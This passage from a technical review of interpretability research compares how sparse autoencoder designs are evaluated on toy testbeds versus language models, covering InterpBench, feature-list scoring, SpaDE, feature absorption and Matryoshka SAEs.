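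The training method swaps activations between inputs. For example, the last answer of the `frac_prevs` program on "xacx" is 1/2. Replacing its `is_x` values with those from "aacx", which are 0, 0, 0 and 1, changes the last answer to 1/4. The trained network must also give 1/4 when researchers make the same swap in the component assigned to `is_x`. An earlier version of the method trained only for this, so other components could still influence the answer. InterpBench also penalizes the network if swapping the activations of any component outside the circuit changes the answer from 1/2. Training continues until the network passes both kinds of test every time on held-out inputs.

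The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's weights are. The models also behave more like ordinary ones when researchers remove the parts a circuit-finding algorithm excludes from the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to test algorithms that look for the components that carry out a task. On this benchmark, an algorithm called ACDC beat a version of its rival, subnetwork probing (*p* about 0.0004), whereas earlier tests had left their order much less clear. This is encouraging for testbeds in general, but it is little evidence about dictionaries, because InterpBench's answer key assigns each variable to a whole attention head or MLP layer and doesn't specify a direction inside it. Gupta and colleagues accept that a feature-finding method such as an SAE should recover the circuit's variables, but they didn't test this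 because each model performs one task and has too few features to show superposition.

### The missing ranking, and the nearest substitute

No published study appears to have trained several SAE designs on compiled or InterpBench models and ranked them, so there is no ranking to compare with the one on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) use an SAE to find circuits, but they don't compare SAE designs. They train one SAE on the outputs of a model's attention heads, using a handful of examples where the model needs the circuit and a handful where it doesn't. A head counts as part of the circuit if its strongest latents on the first kind of example rarely appear on the second. On three GPT-2 Small tasks whose circuits earlier studies had identified, this method matched or beat three existing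 circuit-finding methods in all but one comparison.

A partial substitute appeared in October 2026. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories and built sparsity into the model. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule lets only the eight strongest act on each token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, and an SAE tries to decompose this kind of sum. The model learned its weights in training, so nobody programmed what the neurons mean. But when GPT-4o-mini described a neuron from its strongest examples and then used the description to predict where else it fires, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing.

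The study compared SAEs with transcoders, which have a similar structure but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. For each true vector, the researchers took the cosine similarity of the closest learned direction and averaged over all 8,192:

| Design | SAE: similarity | Transcoder: similarity | SAE: reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.464 | 0.709 | 0.036 |
| BatchTopK | 0.411 | 0.701 | 0.045 |
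| Matryoshka | 0.365 | 0.559 | 0.053 |

Similarity differed by at most 0.0002 across three random seeds. The absolute scores are less impressive than they look, because by a rough calculation 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would already score about 0.24.

TopK leads in every column, but the testbed favours it. The model's neurons follow a TopK rule with eight active per token, and the TopK SAE uses the same rule with the same number. BatchTopK can vary the number of active latents, but this helps little when the true number hardly varies. Each SAE also had as many latents as the layer had neurons, so it had room for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs a quarter as many latents as there were features, and there the Matryoshka SAE recovered features best, as it also tends to on SAEBench. On another set of synthetic activations, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*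 (2026), by an overlapping team, reports that TopK recovered 99.9% of the features while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. The ranking seems to depend heavily on how the testbed is built.

The advantage of transcoders over SAEs is larger and more robust. It held for all three designs, and also for TopK with 4 or 16 active latents, where the transcoder no longer matched the layer's own rule. The SAE could have copied the true vectors into its decoder, but training didn't find them. The result agrees with earlier work by Gonçalo Paulo and others, cited by Korznikov and colleagues, which used a different measure and found transcoders more interpretable than SAEs. Because that finding came first, the testbed didn't predict it, and the agreement concerns the choice between two families of methods rather than the order of SAE designs.

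They also trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original neurons, so this network has superposition, and the sparse layer provides something like an answer key for it. The paper reports no dictionaries trained on this network.

### Two proofs that a language model cannot supply

Researchers can prove which features a compiled model uses by examining its weights. In the `frac_prevs` model, the activations encode whether a letter is "b" or "c", but the output depends only on whether it is "x". The programmer could therefore identify a latent that detects "b" perfectly as irrelevant to the output. In a language model, a latent may also accurately track a property of the text that no later layer uses. Researchers can test for this by changing the activation along the latent's direction and checking whether the output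 changes. This gives good evidence for the inputs they try, but not proof, partly because directions overlap and changing one feature also disturbs others.

Researchers can also use the weights to prove that the list of features is complete. Suppose two SAEs with 100 latents each find the same ten features on a partial list. The first SAE's other 90 latents are meaningless, while the second's match real features missing from the list. The two SAEs get the same score, because a researcher with a partial list can't tell a meaningless latent from one that matches an unlisted feature, and so can't properly penalise the meaningless ones. With a complete list, the second SAE would clearly score higher.

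Two lines of work try to recover, for trained models, part of the ground truth that hand-set weights provide. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) choose a specific task, use labels to compute a dictionary of the concepts relevant to it, and compare SAEs with that dictionary. This gives a reference inside a real language model, although researchers still decide which concepts it includes. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reverse Tracr's process by extracting RASP programs from trained transformers. Their method often recovers short, readable programs from models that generalise to longer inputs than they saw in training. These models are small and trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, so the method doesn't yet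 provide ground truth for a model of ordinary text.

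## A closed list of features against open-ended concepts

A toy testbed scores dictionaries against a finite list of features. Language models have no such list, so their benchmarks rely on proxies, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* This difference could change which method ranks first, because any list divides the world into concepts in one particular way, and a dictionary that divides it differently scores lower.

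### How the list can decide the winner

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the mechanism with an example. Suppose a network represents three shapes, each in three colours. One dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and each shape. Another has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both can reconstruct every input, but the first needs two active latents per input and the second only one, so a sparsity penalty favours the second.

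We can score each dictionary against a list of concepts by taking the F1 score of its best latent for each concept. If all nine combinations are equally common, the "blue square" latent detects blue with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 score is 0.5. The "blue" latent detects blue squares with a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, which also gives 0.5.

| | Six latents (colours, shapes) | Nine latents (combinations) |
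| --- | --- | --- |
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| Average F1, list of six colours and shapes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average F1, list of nine combinations | 0.5 | 1 |

Which method wins depends entirely on which list of features the researcher scores against. With synthetic data, the researcher built the activations from one of the two lists, so scoring against that list is fair. In a language model, the researcher has to guess whether "blue square" is a feature in its own right or a by-product of the sparsity penalty. For the same reason, the researcher can't credit or fault a latent that matches nothing on a partial list.

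The result also depends on the scoring rule. Under a rule like board reconstruction, which pools all the precise latents, both dictionaries would score perfectly on the six-entry list. On the nine-entry list, the six-latent dictionary would score zero because none of its latents is precise enough to count.

Chanin tries to make the list less restrictive on synthetic data by testing dictionaries on logical combinations of known features as well as on single ones. He suggests that a language model might store the concept "is the letter L" as "capital L or lowercase L". This helps with concepts that researchers can build from the list. But combining features doesn't give them meaning, and one of the language-model measures he audits has no synthetic version because it relies on another model to describe each latent in words.

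### Each SAE design assumes a shape for concepts

A testbed can favour a method through more than its list of features. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that the design of an SAE's encoder limits the shape of the concepts its latents can pick out.

In their account, the encoder first computes a score for every latent, *v* = *W*ᵀ*x* + *b*. In the simplest designs, it then replaces *v* with the nearest point in a set of allowed codes. A ReLU SAE allows any code without negative entries. A TopK SAE also requires that at most *k* entries are nonzero. If *v* is (3, −1, 2, 0.5), the ReLU SAE outputs (3, 0, 2, 0.5), and a TopK SAE with *k* = 2 outputs (3, 0, 2, 0).

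The choice of activation function determines where in activation space a latent can fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires wherever a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, that is, on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. A TopK latent fires only where its weighted sum is among the k largest, which gives it wedge-shaped regions that suit concepts that differ in angle.

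Two properties of concepts cause problems for these designs. One is nonlinear separability. If a model represents two concepts along the same direction, with strength 1 for the first and 3 for the second, any threshold low enough to detect the first also detects the second. The other is that concepts can differ in intrinsic dimension, the number of directions a concept needs. Truth may need one direction and the day of the week two, but a TopK SAE uses *k* latents for both.

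Hindupur and colleagues designed a new SAE, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), to handle both properties. Each latent has a prototype *w*, a point in activation space, and the encoder measures the squared distance from the input to every prototype:

$$z = \text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d(x, W)), \qquad d_i = \lVert x - w_i \rVert_2^2$$

Sparsemax maps its input to the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 3 to three prototypes, the activations are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the second squared distance increases to 2, the activations become 1, 0 and 0. The number of active latents therefore varies with the input, and each latent fires only in a region near its prototype.

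| Design | Where a latent fires | Concepts it suits | Active latents per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Linearly separable | Varies |
| TopK | Wedge-shaped regions | Separable by angle, all of the same dimension | Fixed |
| SpaDE | A region near a prototype | Separable by distance | Varies |

### SpaDE from synthetic clusters to images

Hindupur and colleagues compared these four designs in four settings. The first used synthetic data in which each concept was a cluster of points in two dimensions, and the clusters near the origin were not linearly separable. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on one that wasn't separable. TopK did about equally on both, though not especially well, while SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both.

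The second setting had five clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK's error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other three designs used more latents on the larger clusters and stayed below 20% on nearly all of them.

For the third, the researchers trained small two-layer transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar and used parts of speech as the list of concepts. SpaDE's best latents again scored 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech.

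The last setting used activations from DINOv2, a large vision model, on photographs from ten classes. Each SAE had 200 latents. SpaDE had the highest F1 scores on every class, and its best latents scored 1 on four classes, including "French horn" and "gas pump".

SpaDE ranked first on both synthetic clusters and a real network, so the ranking transferred in the weaker sense that the same method won. But in each setting, the concepts on the list exclude one another, since a word has one part of speech and a photograph has one class. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. Language models probably don't share this property, because their activations are supposed to combine many features at once.

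SpaDE's activations always add up to 1, so one latent can rise only if others fall. This suits data with one concept at a time. On synthetic activations that combine several features whose strengths vary independently, this constraint would probably hurt SpaDE, and the older designs might well perform better. A similar match between design and data favored the TopK SAE on the sparse language model described earlier, where exactly eight neurons acted on each token.

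In a shorter article on the same work, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), Hindupur and colleagues conclude that there may be no single best design for all contexts, and they don't present SpaDE as one. They also conclude that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare designs. If they are right, a testbed's ranking should transfer to a language model only to the extent that the model's concepts have the same geometry as the testbed's.

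### Features that need more than one direction

Most synthetic testbeds give each feature a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features in language models that don't fit this description.

They needed a strict definition because any two numbers can be put into one two-dimensional vector. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts *a* and *b* that are either statistically independent, meaning *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*), or never active together. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds an example of parts that are never active together. Points on a circle are irreducible because one coordinate narrows down the other, and both are usually nonzero.

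To find candidates, they grouped the latents of existing SAEs by the similarity of their directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found circles on which the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century appeared in the correct order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

They then tested whether models use the circles. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar prompts about months, the models answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt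 with the other day.

A closed list works badly for such a feature. If the list has seven entries, one per weekday, an SAE with a latent for each day gets a perfect score. If the list has a single entry, "day of the week", each of those latents has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/7, so its F1 score is only 0.25, even though the SAE has found the feature. Engels and colleagues intervened on the plane spanned by a group of SAE latents, and the effect was only slightly smaller than with a plane they had fitted using labels.

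Engels and colleagues found few of these features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method misses them. They give good evidence that some features in language models need more than one direction, but this doesn't show that single directions are a poor model of the rest.

### Do SAEs agree on a list?

If a language model had a fixed list of features, good SAEs should find roughly the same list whatever their size or random seed. Leask and colleagues tested this for SAEs of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

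They first checked completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already has, and can replace its counterparts there instead. They did this with eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma 2 2B. The larger SAEs had latents of both kinds, and those with new information showed that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

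*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the latent directions of the first. In an earlier version of the paper, the meta-SAE had to rebuild 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four for each. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Another language model, given only descriptions of a latent's parts, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

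However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the parts it found describe the latents incompletely. The result is also about SAEs rather than language models. In the coloured-shapes example, a large SAE could learn the nine combinations even though six features are enough to describe the data. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

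Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the effect of the random seed. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and matched each latent in one with a partner in the other. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

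Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained with different seeds on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated. A single training run therefore misses features that a researcher would probably want to credit.

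Standard and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more between seeds than TopK SAEs did, and the standard SAE still agreed more than TopK at equal sparsity. Ranking designs by agreement would therefore put the standard SAE above the newer TopK. But a design can learn the same wrong dictionary from every seed, so agreement alone doesn't establish quality.

More recent work makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents were either stable, reappearing almost every time, or unstable, reappearing almost never. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The 75% figure is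 hard to compare with Paulo and Belrose's lower ones because the models and dictionary sizes differ, and because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered nearly the same subspace in every SAE. The researchers reproduced this pattern on synthetic data: when the known features lay in a low-dimensional subspace, SAEs found the subspace but didn't recover the individual features. Seeds can therefore disagree even when a fixed list of features exists, so their disagreement is weak evidence that a language model has no such list.

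On such synthetic data, a score that matches one latent to one feature could be low both for an SAE that finds the right subspace and for one that finds nothing useful. If one design tends to recover subspaces and another single directions, a testbed could rank them far apart even though they are about equally useful on a language model.

### An answer key for one task in GPT-2

Researchers can write part of an answer key for a real language model if the task is narrow enough. Makelov and colleagues chose sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads that carry out this task. Makelov's team described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

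They then built a dictionary from the labels. The vector for an attribute value is the average activation over all sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{v} = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{value } v) - \bar{a}$$

To reconstruct an activation, they added three of these vectors to the overall average. To edit it, they subtracted the vector for one name, such as Mary, and added the vector for another. They then compared the model's prediction with the one it makes when given activations from a sentence that contains the new name. The predictions matched more than 80% of the time, but the test was weak for the repeated name, because leaving the activation unchanged often gave the same prediction too.

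The dictionary is closer to an answer key than a list of labels is, because it gives a direction for each feature and the edits show that the model's output depends on those directions. Makelov and colleagues used it to evaluate two kinds of SAE, one trained on task sentences and the other on general web text.

The task SAEs and the general SAEs both had many latents with high F1 scores for the attributes or combinations of them, and these latents looked similar in the two kinds. The task SAEs were better for controlling the model, however. Changing two to six of their latents was enough to edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name the model should predict. The general SAEs often needed changes to 32 or more, and they did no better than task SAEs whose directions had stayed random throughout training. A dictionary can therefore score well on F1 against a list and still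 be poor for changing what the model does. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly, so better training might narrow the gap.

With the answer key, the researchers also found a failure that would otherwise be hard to see. In one attention head, both names affected the output, but the task SAEs found latents mainly for the name whose vectors were slightly larger. When the researchers shrank those vectors, the SAEs found more latents for the other name. They call this effect feature occlusion and reproduced it in a toy model.

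The key still covers only three attributes in one type of sentence. It can't show what else the activations contain, or whether a latent that matches none of the attributes is useful elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they might overlook good dictionaries that don't fit their categories. Their control test reduces this risk by letting an algorithm choose which latents to change for each sentence, whatever those latents mean. All the SAEs used the standard L1 design, so the study doesn't rank designs.

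### What a necessary condition can settle

Testbed builders can reply that a closed list still tests a necessary condition. This reply extends the lower-bound argument for synthetic data to any list of known features.

This is a good argument against a method that fails badly on common, one-directional features. Language models appear to have many such features, and in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments the stable latents accounted for most of the performance. But a method can score low even when it has captured the information. The nine-latent dictionary scored 0.5 on colours and shapes while reconstructing every input perfectly, and the weekday latents scored 0.25 while covering the whole circle. Before dropping a method, a researcher should also score groups of latents, or test whether the latents can control the output, as Makelov and colleagues did.

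The condition also has to hold in language models. TopK's failure on clusters of different dimensions counts against it only if language models represent concepts that way. Even a condition that does hold can only rule methods out, not rank the ones that pass.

A researcher can test how much the choice of feature list affects the ranking by scoring the same dictionaries twice, once against single features and once against combinations of those features. If the order of the methods changes, the testbed has no single ranking that could hold for large language models.

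## Feature splitting and absorption

The colours and shapes in the earlier example can occur in any combination, but many concepts are nested. Every comma is a punctuation mark, for example, and the word "short" always starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) say that two features form a hierarchy if one (the child) never fires without the other (the parent). SAEs tend to fail on hierarchies through feature splitting or feature absorption. A testbed can reward a method for avoiding these failures only if its features include hierarchies and its scoring rule detects the failures.

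### Why the sparsity penalty favours absorption

In feature splitting, an SAE represents one feature with several narrower latents. Chanin and colleagues looked for a "starts with L" latent in an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the language model Gemma 2 2B, and found two, one for lowercase "l" and one for capital "L". They don't think this kind of split is necessarily a problem, because a researcher can easily find both latents. Splitting matters more when the SAE loses the general concept, for example when it has latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation.

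Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. A latent for female names might fire on "Mary", "Jane" and "Sarah" but not on "Lily", because another latent fires only on "Lily" and its direction already includes the "female name" direction.

Suppose a parent feature fires on 20% of inputs and its child on 5%, always with the parent. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. A clean dictionary has one latent for each feature. In an absorbed dictionary, the child latent's direction is the sum of the two feature directions, and the parent latent stays off whenever the child latent fires.

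| | Clean latents | Absorbed latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent latent fires on | 20% of inputs | 15% of inputs |
| Child latent fires on | 5% of inputs | 5% of inputs |
| Active latents per input | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Recall of the parent latent | 100% | 75% |

The absorbed dictionary reconstructs the inputs equally well with a fifth fewer active latents, so its loss (reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty) is lower. But the parent latent does not activate in a quarter of the cases where it should.

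Chanin and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty favours every small step in this direction. Call the two feature directions *p* and *c*, and let δ run from 0 (clean) to 1 (fully absorbed). The parent latent's encoder direction is *p* − δ*c*, and the child latent's decoder direction is *c* + δ*p*. When both features are present, the parent latent's activation is 1 − δ and the child latent's is 1, so the reconstruction is

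$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

which is perfect for any δ. With the frequencies above, the average L1 penalty is

$$0.15 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta) = 0.25 - 0.05\,\delta$$

and it falls steadily as absorption increases. The proof lets the child latent's decoder vector grow longer, while many SAEs fix that length at 1. The child latent's activation then has to grow instead, up to about 1.41. Even so, full absorption gives a penalty of about 0.22, which is still below 0.25.

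TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no such penalty, but they have the same incentive. If the parent latent stays off, another latent can take its place among the *k* active ones and reduce the reconstruction error.

### A four-feature toy model and the first letters of words

To test this explanation, Chanin and colleagues generated synthetic activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rare features fire only when the common one did, without changing how often it fired. The SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features. Only the co-occurrence had changed, so the hierarchy must have caused the absorption.

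In a variant where the parent's strength varied between inputs, the absorption became partial. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent's activation was 0.22, compared with 1 when the parent appeared alone. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the latent didn't fire at all. Weaker partial absorption appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features also showed clear absorption.

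On language models, they used a spelling task. Each prompt gives a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with a new word whose first letter the model must give. The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word and used the probes as the reference for judging SAEs. From Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, they tested the SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. They also trained their own SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs detected first letters as well as the probes did.

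One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that detects words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but on "short" a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent does. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's confidence in the right letter. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that pointed along the probe.

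They measure how often this happens with the absorption rate, the fraction of words the probe classifies correctly that count as absorptions. A word counts if every main latent for the letter is inactive on it, a single other latent has by far the largest effect on the answer, and that latent's direction partly matches the probe's.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The paper plots the rates instead of giving a single number, and they vary widely between letters. Wider and sparser SAEs absorbed more, and the researchers conclude that changing the size or sparsity won't solve the problem. The reported rates are probably too low because they leave out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the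 model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

On the chess testbed, the larger of two dictionary sizes scored better on both coverage and board reconstruction. A researcher who relied on those scores might pick the larger dictionary and get more absorption on a language model.

### How testbed scores treat the two failures

Suppose the parent feature on 20% of inputs has four children on 5% each, which never overlap and together account for all its appearances. With clean latents, each of these inputs needs two active latents. If the SAE splits the parent over the four child latents, each needs only one, and a separate parent latent has nothing left to do. As a detector of the parent, each of the four latents has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so

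$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.4$$

Coverage is therefore 0.4. Board reconstruction pools the four latents, which together catch every case, so it gives 1.0.

Suppose a different method produces one latent for the parent with a precision and recall of 0.9. It scores 0.9 on coverage and wins. On board reconstruction it scores 0, because its precision is below the required 0.95, so which method wins depends on the metric.

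Absorption has a smaller effect on the scores. For the dictionary that absorbed one child, three ways of scoring give:

| | Parent feature | Child feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 of the best latent | 0.86 | 1 |
| F1 when precise latents are pooled | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity with the true direction | 1 | 0.71 |

Pooling hides the absorption completely because the child latent is also a precise detector of the parent. The parent latent gets a lower F1 score because it misses cases, although its direction is right. The child latent fires on the right inputs, but its mixed direction lowers its cosine similarity (the basis of MCC).

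Splitting and absorption could explain the gap in the chess results, where the best scores for piece placement were 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on board reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues point to latents for combinations of pieces, but they didn't test whether splitting or absorption contributed. One could check this by counting the high-precision latents for each property and measuring how much their activations overlap.

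The board catalogues contain little hierarchy. A knight on f3 rules out any other piece on f3 but doesn't guarantee a particular piece anywhere else. Chess placements on the same square therefore exclude one another, but the 768 placements don't form parents and children. The same is true of the 128 Othello properties.

The strategy set adds a few real hierarchies. A white queen on any square implies that the player to move still has a queen, so that property has 64 possible children. But it is nearly useless for comparing dictionaries, because even an SAE on a random network detects it well. The ability to castle implies that the white king is on e1, but that is its starting square, and the main placement results exclude pieces on their starting squares.

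The chess model may still represent hierarchies that the catalogue omits. For example, it might have a feature for a common opening position that always includes a knight on f3. A latent for that position could absorb the knight feature, which would lower the knight's coverage score. The researcher couldn't trace the drop to the opening, because the opening isn't in the catalogue.

### The Matryoshka loss

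In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues change the loss so that absorption costs something. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a list ℳ of prefix sizes. Each prefix has to reconstruct the input without help from later latents:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

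Here *x̂ₘ* is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, and the last term is a standard addition that helps prevent latents from going unused. Early latents appear in every reconstruction, so they lower the loss most if they capture general features, while later latents can specialise.

In the example with one parent and one child, suppose the first prefix contains only the parent latent and the second contains both latents. In the clean dictionary, the first prefix misses the child's direction on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent latent is inactive on those inputs, so the first prefix misses both directions and the average error is 0.10. The second prefix reconstructs every input perfectly in either dictionary. Absorption now adds 0.05 to the error and removes 0.05 active latents per input. It lowers the loss only if the penalty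 for one active latent is larger than the penalty for leaving a whole feature out of the reconstruction.

This argument assumes that the first latent points along the parent. *HiPACE* (2026), which analyses a similar case formally, notes that this needs an additional assumption. By a rough calculation that ignores sparsity and offsets, the loss in the example is lowest when the first latent tilts about 9 degrees from the parent towards the child, because the tilt reduces the error when the first latent is used alone. This mixing of correlated features in a narrow dictionary is called hedging. The Matryoshka loss therefore reduces absorption but doesn't guarantee that the latents match the feature directions exactly.

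### From a synthetic tree to Gemma

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues first tested the loss on a synthetic hierarchy modelled on the one in *A is for Absorption*. The hierarchy is a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature can fire only if its parent does. They trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, both with ReLU and 20 latents. The Matryoshka SAE used ten randomly chosen prefixes per batch. In the standard SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, but in the Matryoshka SAE they kept firing. The Matryoshka SAE's learned directions also matched the true ones, with only small overlaps.

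The test is otherwise easy, because each SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features and the space had enough dimensions for the features to avoid superposition.

The next test used a four-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its general latent still fired on "Lily".

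The main test used the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAEs had 65,536 latents with five nested prefixes, the smallest with 2,048. The researchers compared them with six designs from SAEBench, trained on the same data in the same order. The most informative comparison is with BatchTopK, because the Matryoshka SAEs used the same activation function and differed mainly in the nested loss. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

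| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The absorption rate here uses SAEBench's version of the measure, which also counts latents that fire too weakly, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Chanin and colleagues.

The Matryoshka SAEs also did better on tests that didn't involve first letters. In one, the researchers trained a classifier on data in which profession and gender were confounded, then removed the latents for gender and checked whether the classifier became better at recognising the profession. In another, they removed the latents for one concept and checked whether classifiers for other concepts still worked. The Matryoshka SAEs clearly beat all six other designs on both. They also did best at predicting labels from a single latent when L0 was low.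 As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse.

This design reconstructed activations slightly worse than the others and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0, replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions hurt its predictions about as much as with the other designs, so the worse reconstruction may not matter much there.

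Variants of the loss support the explanation. Using three prefixes instead of five improved the model's predictions but increased absorption, while using ten reduced absorption slightly but made the predictions much worse. Giving more weight to the full reconstruction also increased absorption. So the nested loss itself seems to reduce absorption, and researchers can accept somewhat more absorption in exchange for a better reconstruction.

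Most of these measurements come from one language model, and the absorption rate was measured only on first letters, as the conference version of the paper acknowledges. Within those limits, this is the clearest case of a problem diagnosed on a toy testbed whose fix also helped on language models. The synthetic hierarchy isolated a cause of the failure, and the new loss removed the failure there and sharply reduced it on Gemma.

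The transfer is still narrow. The synthetic test compared only two designs, on data chosen to produce absorption, so it showed which was better on one problem but didn't produce a ranking of methods that could transfer. On the chess model, the Matryoshka SAE had no significant advantage, so a researcher who screened designs on chess alone would have had no reason to choose it. The nearly flat catalogue may explain the lack of advantage. The result is also weak evidence that absorption wasn't the main reason for the low chess coverage, since if it had been, a remedy for absorption should have raised coverage.

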